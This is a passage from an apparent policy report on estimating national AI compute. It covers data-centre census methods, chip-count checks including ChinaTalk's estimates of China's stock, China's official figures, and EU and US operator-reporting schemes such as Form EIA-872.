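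| 2 | by Feb 2025 | June–Sept 2026 | Dec 2026 | C | 46–61 MW |
| 6 | by Aug 2026 | not yet | Nov 2027–May 2028 | D | 135–178 MW |

The lower power figure assumes that 76% of the racks are in use, and the higher one assumes that all of them are. Neither includes the error in the cooling estimate, which a full record should add. Compute needs its own, much wider range because there is more uncertainty about the chips than about the power.

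Most of the operating dates are intervals because a satellite image shows only that a change happened before the picture was taken. Building 5 still needed some work on 12 May 2026 and was running on 18 August, so it could have started at any point in those 14 weeks. The interval for Building 6 comes from the two durations that Epoch AI averaged for its forecast. Earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, and a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days. Using either duration alone would move the forecast date by about three months.

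The unconfirmed second phase can have a row too, with a D and no operating date, which keeps it out of the total.

Each row should cover the smallest part of a site that can come into use separately, which is sometimes a pair of buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* describes a site in Georgia where Building 1 looked ready before Building 2. The Fairwater design pairs its buildings, so Epoch AI waited and counted the two together.

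### Adding the rows into a national series

With rows like these, the national figure for any date is a simple sum:

National capacity on a date = sum of the capacities of all buildings with an operating date on or before it

Microsoft's two Fairwater sites can show how this works for the United States.

| Date | What opened | IT power added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | Atlanta, Buildings 1 and 2 | 321 MW | 321 MW |
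| 16 April 2026 | Wisconsin, Building 1 | 369 MW | 690 MW |
| 14 June 2026 | Atlanta, Buildings 3 and 4 | 315 MW | 1,005 MW |

On a chart, the total rises in steps. It stays at 321 MW for six months and then more than doubles in a day. A straight line between the first two points would show about 505 MW in mid-January 2026, although nothing had opened since October. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch AI's figures, offers both straight lines and smooth curves. On the straight-line version, it marks the dates when someone looked at a site and warns that the line between them is "inference". Straight lines are fine for showing the general trend, but a total for a particular day should come from the steps.

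The steps are also a simplification, since a large building fills with working servers over weeks or months. Microsoft's Wisconsin site went from start-up in April to full operation in June. The simplification has a large effect on the figure for one site, but a much smaller effect on a national total that covers dozens of sites at different stages.

When operating dates are uncertain, a census needs two records of capacity over time, one using the earliest possible dates and one using the latest. For Horinger on 30 June 2026, the earliest dates give 170 MW and the latest give 87 MW. An extra image taken that day could have shown which figure was right, but it would have had to be high-resolution, because free satellite images aren't sharp enough to show whether a fan is turning.

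### How long a building takes

According to GlobeSt (2026), the large sites in Epoch AI's census took between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. Horinger's first AI building took 20 months from land clearing, while the much larger first buildings at Fairwater Atlanta and Fairwater Wisconsin took 30 and 33 months. However, Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale data centres could take two years or less.

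These figures measure from different starting points. Land clearing is the easiest start to see from space, but it can make later phases seem slower to build than they were. Workers began clearing all three zones at Horinger in October 2023, so measuring from that date will give Building 6 a build time of more than four years, though Epoch AI expects it to take less than two from the start of its shell. The table above therefore measures from the start of each shell.

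Build times may also be falling. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used weekly satellite monitoring to examine 138 American projects due to open in 2025, and found that the median build was five months shorter than in its older data. Large sites were generally no slower than small ones. The fastest project was Meta's, which put GPUs in climate-controlled tents before the permanent buildings were ready. Its first structures appeared eight weeks after land clearing began. SynMax sells this kind of data. It also leaves extreme delays out of its medians, so its figures describe projects that went fairly smoothly. They may not apply elsewhere, since the Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that American projects move faster than those in most other countries.

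### When a phase slips or stops

The Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates fell behind its first schedule. In October 2024, its developer, Khazna, announced that the site would have 20 halls of 5 MW each and be operational by the third quarter of 2025. According to a press release on 21 April 2025, the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with a satellite image from 3 April, in which part of the site still had no foundations. In August, what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion.

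Khazna's April update also moved the target to December 2026, but the new date was for "the initial project phase", whereas the first announcement had given a date for the whole facility. A census-taker who replaced the old date with the new one would record 100 MW for December 2026, although Khazna had promised only an unspecified part of that.

Fairwater Wisconsin, Microsoft's campus in the village of Mount Pleasant, began with three plots: 215 acres for the first phase, 115 acres just west of it, and 791 acres further northwest. In January 2025 the company paused work on the second and third plots but continued the first phase. *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*, from the state's public radio network, WPR, quotes a spokesperson who said that Microsoft was evaluating the project's scope and "recent changes in technology" that might affect the design.

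Work on the two plots restarted and then stopped again by March, this time without an explanation. WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant site again* mentions, as another possible reason, a report by the investment bank TD Cowen that Microsoft was cancelling leases elsewhere and might have more data centres than it needed. Microsoft later came back with a new layout for the largest plot, which fits the redesign explanation better, but both could be true. Its agreement with the village did not require it to start the second phase until July 2030.

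Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* gives 1 November 2025 as the start date for foundation and steel work on the second phase, about ten months after the first pause. Some of this work must have started earlier, because Epoch AI saw a foundation and a finished substation there in September. During the pause, neither "paused" nor "under construction" would have described the whole site, because work continued on the first building, which opened ahead of schedule, but not on the other two plots.

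The opening date of the second building is still uncertain. In September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said it would open "in about 2027, or after" (WPR, 2025). Microsoft has since said early 2028. Epoch AI estimates February 2027, based partly on the gap between land clearing for the two buildings and on Microsoft's assurance in March 2025 that the first phase was on track. Neither is good evidence of when the second phase will finish after a long pause, so Microsoft's date seems more reliable. A cautious census would record the full range of dates, which leaves it uncertain whether 368 MW will be available at the end of 2027.

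The plans for the largest plot have changed too. In January 2026 the village approved up to 15 more data centres, which Microsoft could build over the next decade (Lehr, 2026, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*). By May, contractors were grading the land for a group of nine. Epoch AI assumes all nine will open two years later, on 13 May 2028, which would add 1,526 MW in a single day. That date is a useful placeholder, but it repeats the problem of giving a whole site one date. The buildings will almost certainly open in several steps, and some could open much later.

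SynMax says it has never seen a project cancelled after land clearing. Fairwater fits that record so far, but its plans have changed. In October 2026 Microsoft reduced the nine buildings to seven while raising the total floor area from about 5.2 to 5.8 million square feet, according to *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026). A village official expects the floor area to keep changing. A census-taker who deleted two of nine equal rows would cut the planned power by 22%, even though Microsoft now plans 12% more floor space. It would be better to close all nine rows on the date of the change and open seven new ones, each with a new power estimate.

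## Adding up a national total and checking it against chip counts

Adding up the rows of a census gives the capacity of known sites, but some sites always go unnoticed. Chip sales help show how much is missing. A handful of companies make most of the world's accelerators, so analysts can estimate how many exist without knowing where they are.

### How Epoch AI estimates coverage

Epoch AI compares its census with an estimate of all the AI chips in the world:

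Coverage = AI compute at tracked sites ÷ AI compute of all chips sold

The 46% result for 3 December 2026 means the real total is about 2.2 times the tracked one (1 ÷ 0.46). The 90% confidence interval runs from 1.3 times (1 ÷ 0.79) to 3.3 times (1 ÷ 0.30), so anyone scaling up the tracked figure might need to add as little as 30% or as much as 230%.

The figure for chips sold comes from a database that You, Somala and Edelman (2025) describe in *Data on AI Chip Sales*. It tracks the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Few of these companies publish how many chips they sell, so the estimates draw on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*).

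This total leaves out the smaller Chinese chipmakers and Meta's in-house chips, which makes coverage look higher than it is. But it also includes chips that buyers haven't switched on yet, which makes coverage of running chips look lower than it is. If a tenth of the chips sold were not yet running, coverage of the rest would be 51% instead of 46%.

The ratio's numerator and denominator aren't fully independent either, because Epoch AI often infers a site's chips from the same sales data. If the data overstated the share of the newest chips, both compute figures would be too high and the ratio might hardly change.

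### Why one country's coverage can be different

Using a census's average worldwide coverage to estimate a national total can badly distort the result. Suppose a census tracks 4.6 million of the world's 10 million H100e, or 46%. It has found 4.4 million of one country's 8 million and 0.2 million of another's 2 million. Dividing both tracked figures by 0.46 gives about 9.6 million for the first country, which is 20% too high, and about 0.43 million for the second, which is nearly 80% too low.

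Coverage probably does vary this much, because Epoch AI's selection rules and sources favour some kinds of site. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, to balance a mostly American list. With some exceptions, it includes only data centres that opened in 2024 or later, so it will miss many older halls that their owners have refitted with accelerators. It also tends to miss sites below 100 MW and sites without public permits. A company's cluster in a rented room of a shared building is even harder to find, because there may be no announcement and the cooling equipment outside serves every tenant.

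An earlier census, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10 to 20% of the world total in March 2025, but it describes its split between countries as broadly representative. Federal Reserve staff (2026) were more cautious when they charted Epoch AI's data on AI clusters. They treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they lacked information.

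A census that undercounts China's compute can still overstate China's share, if it misses a larger fraction of the compute in the United States. This may have inflated China's 15% share in MUFG's chart, which credits the same two organisations. Epoch AI has since used customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts about 10% of the compute since 2022 in China, including chips that China makes itself, and 72% in the United States.

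### Counting China's chips

The fullest public count for China is in Aqib Zakaria's 2026 article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Zakaria tried to count every chip that Chinese companies had obtained by any route.

| Route | AI compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 H100e | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 H100e | 193,500–1,345,000 |
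| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 H100e | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 H100e | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the most certain part, because the sellers are public companies that file accounts. About 1.5 million of the nearly 2 million chips (76%) are H20s, a slow chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules and sold in China until April 2025. H20s make up only 48% of the compute. Zakaria argues that the H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models, because it has a lot of memory bandwidth, which H100-equivalents don't take into account.

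For smuggling in 2024, Zakaria used a median of 140,000 chips from CNAS (2025), an American think tank. CNAS extrapolated from known cases with a probabilistic model and gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. For 2025, he ran a simulation 200,000 times, each time picking a random value for every uncertain input. The median was 240,000 H100e until news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. He raised the lower bound to reflect the news, and the median rose to 312,000. The estimate is still very uncertain, since one case moved it by 30%.

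Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate for smuggling through 2025, 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Using Epoch AI's median would raise Zakaria's total to about 3.05 million H100e, well within his range.

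Huawei made 78% of the compute from Chinese chips, about 701,000 H100e. The rest comes from nine smaller companies. The largest of them is T-Head, Alibaba's chip business, with 70,500 H100e. Figures for some of these companies stop in mid-2025. Zakaria doubts that Chinese chips deliver all the speed their makers advertise, and a count based on specifications can't show whether they do.

Rented chips are the largest part and the least certain. Zakaria estimated the size of clusters that serve Chinese companies abroad, of which the most important is one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. He then added a multiplier for clusters that nobody has discovered. He asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him. A census of China should leave these chips out, because a census of Malaysia will count the ones in Johor.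 (Whether they should matter for export controls is a separate question.)

The range for the total seems to come from adding up the four lower ends and the four upper ends, and the smuggling range was built the same way. That makes the range too wide if the errors are independent, since all four estimates are unlikely to be far too low at once. The usual rough correction is to square the distance from each estimate to its limit, add the squares and take the square root, which narrows the range to about 2.2 to 4.0 million. However, the errors may be linked, for example because companies that can't smuggle chips have more reason to rent them.

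Zakaria's count also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out or include pending orders. Burnout has probably had little effect so far. Even if every Nvidia A100 that China bought before the first export controls had failed, the total would fall by only 2%. Pending orders for Nvidia's H200 could change the total much more if regulators approve them.

### An estimate from the demand side

A day later, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino. He asked how much computing China's AI services need, and worked back to the number of chips:

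- Running finished models, which the industry calls inference, keeps 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. He assumed that chips in service are busy 55% of the time, so the work needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e.
- Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumed that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, or 2,336 hours per chip. The work needs 298 million ÷ 2,336 = 128,000 H100e.
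- Together these come to about 558,000 H100e, the smallest stock that could do the work.
- He assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at a given moment, because many are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. That gives 558,000 ÷ 0.2 = 2.8 million H100e.

Some of the inputs have a factual basis. For the training figure, Corvino started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, then raised that number by half because he suspects Chinese developers of understating their computing. Other inputs are closer to guesses, such as his assumption that business use of AI in China is 40% of the American level. He was least confident about the 45,000 H100e he allowed for surveillance, military and industrial systems.

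Corvino and Zakaria didn't share their figures until both had finished, so neither could have adjusted his answer to match. Their agreement is still weak evidence, and their central figures match so closely mostly by luck. Corvino's last step divides by 20%, which multiplies his result by five, and he took the 20% from conversations and from the range that other people commonly propose. With 30% his answer would be 1.9 million, and with 10% it would be 5.6 million. Zakaria's total could have been twice as large and still have fallen between those two figures.

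Corvino's and Zakaria's totals may not describe the same chips. Corvino's 20% utilization rate refers to chips that China has bought, while 36% of Zakaria's total is chips that Chinese companies rent. Corvino's 2.8 million is more than 50% higher than the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria places inside China. Some of the work Corvino counted may run on rented chips, but 20% would be the wrong rate for those, because a customer who pays by the hour is unlikely to leave four chips in five idle.

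Together, the two articles support an order-of-magnitude estimate, which is all Zakaria claims. China's companies very probably have access to millions of H100e, rather than hundreds of thousands or tens of millions. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* restates the result as "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million", a far narrower range than either calculation can justify.

China's share of the world total depends heavily on which chips are counted. The two ChinaTalk rows below use a world total of 20 million H100e, which Zakaria cites from Epoch AI.

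| Chips counted as China's | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| Owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | just over 5% |
| Inside China, ChinaTalk | 9% |
| Shipped to or made in China since 2022, Epoch AI | about 10% |
| Inside China or rented abroad, ChinaTalk | 14% |
| At sites in the data behind MUFG's chart | 15% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* and describes the end of 2025. The rows aren't independent, since Zakaria took his figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI. The fourth row's figure is nearly three times the first's, mainly because it also counts smuggled and rented chips.

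### China's official figure

A ChinaTalk reader asked whether an official figure changed Zakaria's estimate. The figure is 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing", the Chinese government's term for AI computing, at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The reader had found the figure in a March 2026 speech, and China's National Data Administration published it in its *Digital China Development Report (2025)* on 8 June.

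To convert it, an analyst needs to know the number format, because most AI chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Xinhua's account of the report gives the format as FP16, which is 16-bit. The English summary in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives only the total, so a reader who relied on it could be wrong by a factor of two:

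- If the figure is 16-bit: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) = about 1.61 million H100e.
- If the figure is 8-bit: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = about 0.80 million H100e.

The first calculation also assumes that China's chips double their speed at 8 bits, as the H100 does. In the Henan Provincial Government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025), an engineer at the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads describes the gain from 8-bit numbers as a doubling. Some chips don't support 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed for those. If no chip in China gained speed from 8-bit numbers, or if operators had reported advertised speeds that assume sparsity, the official figure would equal only 0.80 million H100e. Neither is likely to be true of the whole stock. Nvidia's A100, H800 and H20 all double their speed at 8 bits, and Nvidia chips supply about half of the compute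 that Zakaria places inside China.

The official figure should be compared only with chips inside China:

| | AI compute |
|---|---|
| Official figure, 16-bit | 1.61 million H100e |
| Official figure, if it were 8-bit | 0.80 million H100e |
| ChinaTalk, all chips inside China | 1.82 million H100e (1.1–3.0 million) |
| ChinaTalk, without smuggled chips | 1.37 million H100e |

On the 16-bit reading, the official figure is 12% below Zakaria's count with smuggled chips and 18% above his count without them. This is roughly what we would expect if operators had declared some of their smuggled chips, but there could be other explanations. For instance, the figure could include old chips that Zakaria left out and exclude new ones still in storage. On the 8-bit reading, the figure would be below the bottom of his range. The agreement with Zakaria's count is better evidence for the 16-bit reading than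 Corvino's estimate is, because it doesn't depend on guessing how busy the chips are.

Earlier official figures are a reason for caution. According to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）*, a report on AI computing from CAICT, a government research institute, China had 788,000 petaflops at the end of June 2025, also in FP16. If both official figures are right, the total doubled in six months, an increase of about 810,000 H100e. Nvidia had stopped selling the H20 in April, and Zakaria's median for smuggling in the whole of 2025 is 312,000 H100e. Chinese chipmakers would have had to supply at least 500,000 H100e in half a year, more than half of all he thinks they had ever made. Some of the increase could be chips that arrived earlier but weren't installed until a data centre was ready. But it seems likely that the two agencies counted different things, or that the later count was more complete.

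Comparing with 2024 is even riskier. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the previous edition of its report, gives 280,000 petaflops for computing of all kinds, in the 32-bit format FP32. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) puts the AI part at 90,000. A rise from 90,000 to 1.59 million would mean that China's AI compute grew almost 18-fold in a year. If the 90,000 is also in FP32, much of the apparent growth comes from the change of format, since an H100 is about 15 times as fast in FP16 as in ordinary FP32.

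The government could directly monitor only part of the total. In late December 2025, a new national platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops, about 54% of the year-end figure, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). CGTN (2026) reported that the platform had connected 1.37 million of 1.88 million petaflops, or 73%, by the end of March 2026. The rest of each total presumably came from surveys or estimates.

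Xinhua also reports that China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators at the end of 2025, or at least 420,000 chips in total. Zakaria counts about 4.4 million legal and Chinese-made chips in the country. Unless most of the 42 clusters are far larger than the minimum, most of China's accelerators are in smaller groups, which a census of very large sites would miss.

### What American shipment data can show

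For the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also starts from equipment rather than sites, but it estimates electricity use instead of compute. It updated its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* in June 2026. The laboratory bought data on shipments of servers and AI chips from the market research firm IDC, compared them with figures from a rival, Omdia, and worked out how many servers were in use each year:

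Servers in use = last year's servers + servers shipped this year − servers retired this year

It assumes that servers with accelerators last five years, and calculates electricity use by multiplying the number of servers in use by their average power draw and by PUE. It estimates that the United States had 30.9 million servers in 2024, of which 4.2 million had accelerators, and that its data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

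Shipment data count every server wherever it goes, so they include those in the small sites, refitted halls and rented rooms that a census misses. But they don't show which state a server is in, who controls it or whether the building has power.

The data include just over 7 million accelerators for 2024, of which 73%, or about 5.1 million, were GPUs. H100s and H200s dominated, but the report doesn't give their exact share, which makes these figures hard to convert into AI compute. The total would be about 5.1 million H100e if nearly all the GPUs were as fast as an H100, but about 2.6 million if only half were and the rest were too slow to add much.

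The chip numbers are uncertain too. IDC and Omdia generally estimate the number of chips by dividing a manufacturer's estimated revenue by an assumed price. For chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves, IDC uses its world figure as its American figure, although Google rents out its TPUs in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Newer forecasts have cut the number of accelerators due to ship in 2030 by as much as half but raised expected revenue. Buyers are getting fewer but more powerful chips, so the number of units could fall while compute rises. The report treats all advanced GPUs shipped after 2026 as equivalent to Nvidia's B300, which is reasonable for estimating electrical power but would hide later gains in speed per watt.

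Electricity use can also rise without any new chips. In one scenario, the laboratory assumes that inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle. This raises projected consumption in 2030 by more than 20%, to 782 TWh, with the same equipment.

The Chinese estimate also depends on how busy inference servers are. Berkeley Lab used to assume 40%, but after talking to people in the industry it now assumes a much lower rate that reaches 20% in 2030. It admits that no measurements confirm this. Corvino assumed 55%, using a slightly different definition. At 20%, his minimum estimate of China's stock would be 1.3 million H100e instead of 558,000.

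The American electricity figures allow a rough check on Epoch AI's coverage. The sites it tracks have 20.4 GW of total facility power. If that is 46% of the world's AI capacity, and 72% of the world's capacity is in the United States, American AI data centres have about 32 GW. Running at 60 to 80% of that power, they would use 168 to 224 TWh a year. Berkeley Lab's growth rates imply that all American data centres will use about 302 TWh in 2026, so AI would account for 56 to 74% of the total. Yet Berkeley Lab doesn't expect AI servers' share to reach 55% until 2030.

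Some of this gap arises because the first figure is a rate for the end of the year, the 55% leaves out the servers' cooling, and a census can cover a different share of power than of compute. But if coverage were 79%, AI's share would be 32 to 43%, which fits much better. Either Epoch AI has found more of the total than its central estimate suggests, or Berkeley Lab's forecast for AI is too low.

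### Reporting a national total

A government should publish its total as a range, with a date, and state how much of it comes from known sites and how much only from chip counts. The two figures must not be added together, because a chip in a known data centre is in both. The part without an address is the difference:

Unlocated compute = compute from the chip count − compute at known sites

Suppose Ardenia's officials have found sites with 5,000 H100e and estimate from import records that the country has 9,000, with a range of 7,000 to 12,000. They could report "7,000 to 12,000 H100e on 31 December, most likely 9,000, including 5,000 at known sites". An inspector would know that the other 4,000 have not been located. Chips that Ardenian companies rent abroad would go on a separate line. Without import records, the officials could only scale up the 5,000 by the world's average coverage. This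 gives 11,000, with a range of 6,500 to 16,500, but Ardenia's coverage may be very different from the average.

Reported in the same form, China's total at the end of 2025 would be 1.1 to 3.0 million H100e, most likely 1.8 million, with almost all of it estimated from chip counts. Huawei's Horinger campus, one of the largest AI sites in China, would account for only about 4% of that total, even including the buildings that opened in 2026.

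Sometimes the total for the known sites will be higher than the chip count. The census takers may have counted a building that isn't running or assumed that a site has newer chips than it does, or a delivery may be missing from the import records. Officials should find the cause before they publish either number.

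## Requiring operators to report: official surveys and registers

Operators know most of what outside census-takers have to estimate. A company that runs a data centre can look up how many accelerators it has, which models they are, how much power they draw and which customers pay for them. A government that can compel answers can get these figures directly instead of estimating the number of chips from visible equipment such as cooling towers. It can also learn about hardware that isn't visible from outside, such as a cluster in a rented room or an old hall refitted with accelerators.

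Governments have mostly used this power to ask about electricity. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, was an exception because it required reporting on computing power. Energy officials designed the main existing and planned schemes in Europe and the United States, and they did not set out to measure AI compute.

### Thresholds and shared buildings

Any reporting law needs a size threshold. The EU's threshold is 500 kW of installed IT power. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, has proposed 1 MW of IT design capacity for a national survey. A register for PJM, the company that runs the grid across 13 American states, starts at 50 MW of load. The table shows roughly how much compute a site just under each threshold could hold. The estimates use the chip and server power figures from SpaceX's filing and NVIDIA's guide, and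 a peak PUE of 1.4 for the last row.

| Threshold | Filled with H100s | Filled with B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 500 kW of IT power | 345 H100e | 555 H100e |
| 1 MW of IT power | 690 H100e | 1,110 H100e |
| 50 MW of load | 24,600 H100e | 39,600 H100e |

A company that wanted to keep 100,000 H100e out of EIA's survey would need more than 90 sites full of B300s, compared with three to stay off a 50 MW register. Either of the lower thresholds is therefore good enough for finding large AI clusters, and reducing it further would mostly add ordinary server rooms.

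The definition of a site determines whether a company can avoid reporting by splitting one up. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on an article on the legal website JD Supra, EIA's definition covers stand-alone buildings and clearly separated parts of buildings that house computing equipment, along with their power and cooling systems. It also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by dividing such a campus into 0.9 MW halls. But if a company files a single return for a partly built campus, such as Huawei's at Horinger, officials can't see the campus's separate phases.

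Deciding who should file is harder. Suppose a landlord in Ardenia owns a building with 20 MW of IT power and rents it to three companies. One tenant has 12 MW of accelerators, and the others have 5 MW and 3 MW of ordinary servers. The landlord can read its own electricity meters but may not know what is in the racks. The tenants know their equipment, but officials may never have heard of the smallest one. If officials survey the landlord and all three tenants and add up the answers, they count the same 20 MW twice and get 40 MW.

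It would probably be best for the landlord and tenants to file under the same site number, with the landlord describing the building and each tenant describing its equipment. Officials would take the total power from the landlord's return and the chip data from the tenants' returns. If the landlord reported 20 MW and the tenants' returns added up to only 17 MW, officials would know that somebody with 3 MW hadn't answered, and the landlord could tell them who it was.

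Even a tenant may not know what the chips are used for if it rents them to others. Colossus 1 is a simple case because Anthropic is the only customer, but a cloud company may have thousands.

### The European returns

The EU has required data centres to report since 2024, under its revised Energy Efficiency Directive. Owners and operators of data centres of 500 kW or more report once a year, unless the site serves only defence or civil protection. They report installed IT power, floor area, total electricity use and the part that goes to computing equipment. They also report water use, reused heat, renewable energy, data traffic, and the capacity of servers and storage. The European Commission uses this data to calculate ratios such as PUE.

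The server capacity field comes closest to measuring compute, but it relies on a benchmark for general-purpose servers, so it is a poor guide to AI compute. The 2024 rules have no field for the number or model of accelerators, and none that separates AI from other work.

The 2026 release covers 776 data centres with 6.4 GW of installed IT power, an average of about 8.2 MW each. This is well short of the EU total. The International Data Center Authority, an industry body, estimated in 2026 that Germany alone had 5.5 GW. If both figures were complete and measured the same thing, the other 26 member states would have only 0.9 GW between them, which is implausible because they include France, Ireland and the Netherlands.

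Different definitions could account for part of the gap. If the German estimate refers to total facility power, it would equal 3.9 GW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. The estimate may also include sites below 500 kW. But 3.9 GW would still be 61% of the reported total for the whole EU, so either the estimate is much too high or many returns are missing.

The missing returns include Ireland's. Ireland is one of the places where cloud companies have built most heavily relative to the country's size, and so many of its sites are hyperscale that omitting them affects the European total more than their number suggests. Member states set their own penalties and have to chase late operators themselves, so the pressure to file varies by country.

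Even completed returns from shared buildings can be inaccurate. A landlord knows how much power it has leased to a tenant, but the tenant may have installed less equipment than the lease allows. If a tenant leases 10 MW but has installed only 6 MW of equipment, a landlord that reports 10 MW overstates installed IT power by two thirds.

Most of the 6.4 GW is probably not for AI. Epoch AI's sites have 15.7 GW of IT power, and if that is 46% of the world's AI capacity, the total is about 34 GW. The EU has under 5% of the world's AI compute, which would take less than 1.7 GW if its chips are about as efficient as the average. This limit is rough, because older chips would need more power for the same compute. The European returns can't improve on it, because they don't distinguish 10 MW of accelerators from 10 MW of web servers.

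Outsiders can't check individual sites either. The Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU, and keeps the individual returns confidential. A researcher with a good list of German data centres therefore can't find out which of them failed to file.

### From voluntary pilots to Form EIA-872

The United States has no equivalent yet, and national figures such as those in Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* depend on data from market research firms. On 25 March 2026, the EIA launched three pilot surveys, one in Texas, one in Washington state, and one covering Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies operating data centres in these regions, and asked each about the energy use of at least one site there. The Texas and Washington state pilots used web forms, and the third used interviews.

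The pilots couldn't have produced a regional or national total, because answering was voluntary and a company with 20 sites could describe only its most efficient one. EIA was mainly testing its questions, and a small sample is reasonable for that.

On the day the pilots began, US senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley called for much more demanding reporting, which would be compulsory and annual for data centres and other large users of electricity. In their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they asked for hourly, annual and peak consumption, and for the energy use of AI servers compared with that of general cloud computing. They also recommended making the information public.

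EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied on 9 April that the agency planned to develop a compulsory survey after a second round of pilots in at least three more states. The letter (EIA, 2026) lists the pilots' topics as annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, type of data centre, year of construction, floor area, PUE, "server metrics", cooling and core infrastructure. Each respondent would get only some of the questions. AI isn't on the list, and the letter doesn't address the senators' request to separate it from other computing.

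EIA formally proposed the survey on 27 November in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the new Form EIA-872 would go to every American data centre with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity. EIA expects 1,400 respondents, each filing one return a year. It would run the survey in 2027 to collect data for 2026. It is taking comments on the proposal until 26 January 2027.

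The notice describes the survey's contents only as energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". It doesn't list the questions or mention accelerators or AI workloads. It also leaves open whether companies will have to answer, although Abbey's letter said that the national survey would be compulsory. EIA could add a count of accelerators under physical characteristics or under the pilots' "server metrics", and the comment period is an obvious time to ask for one.

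The expected number of returns is less than half the number of operating American data centres in Hatfield's summary. Many of those data centres may be smaller than 1 MW, and a campus with eight buildings may need only one return. If these don't explain the difference, EIA's list of data centres is incomplete, and sites missing from it won't get a form. EIA could compare its list with commercial directories and with censuses such as Epoch AI's before it sends out the forms.

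The survey also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. A 30-day comment period must follow the current 60-day one, and the office then has up to 30 more days to decide (Congressional Research Service, 2026). EIA could have its answer by late March 2027 if it lost no time between the steps, but agencies usually take much longer. Approval lasts three years at most, after which EIA would have to repeat the process.

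### What an annual energy figure hides

A yearly electricity total is a poor guide to capacity when a site is growing. A data centre that opens on 1 October and draws a steady 100 MW uses about 221 GWh by the end of the year. A 25 MW site that runs all year uses almost the same amount, so the two would look equally large from annual totals alone. Peak demand or the opening date of each building would distinguish them.

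Annual returns are also slow. A site that opens in January 2027 would first appear in a return filed in 2028, by which time its owner could have doubled its size. That delay is tolerable for electricity statistics, but an inspector checking a limit on compute would need to hear about a large new cluster within weeks. More frequent reporting is possible in principle, since China's national platform already monitors most of the country's reported AI computing directly. A smaller step for operators who currently report nothing would be an annual return, plus a short notice whenever a large block of chips comes into use.

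### Asking utilities instead

Utilities know about every large customer they supply, whether or not the customer answers surveys, so ERCOT's audit of planned Texas data centres starts with them. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) describes the register that PJM proposed in July 2026 as part of a plan that could cut large users' electricity supply during shortages.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity trade between states, then rejected much of PJM's wider programme. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC objected to the proposed cuts for large users without matching new generation because they intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory. FERC seems to have kept the register, since 商傳媒 reported in December that it had approved a requirement for utilities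 to list customers of 50 MW or more in a large-load register.

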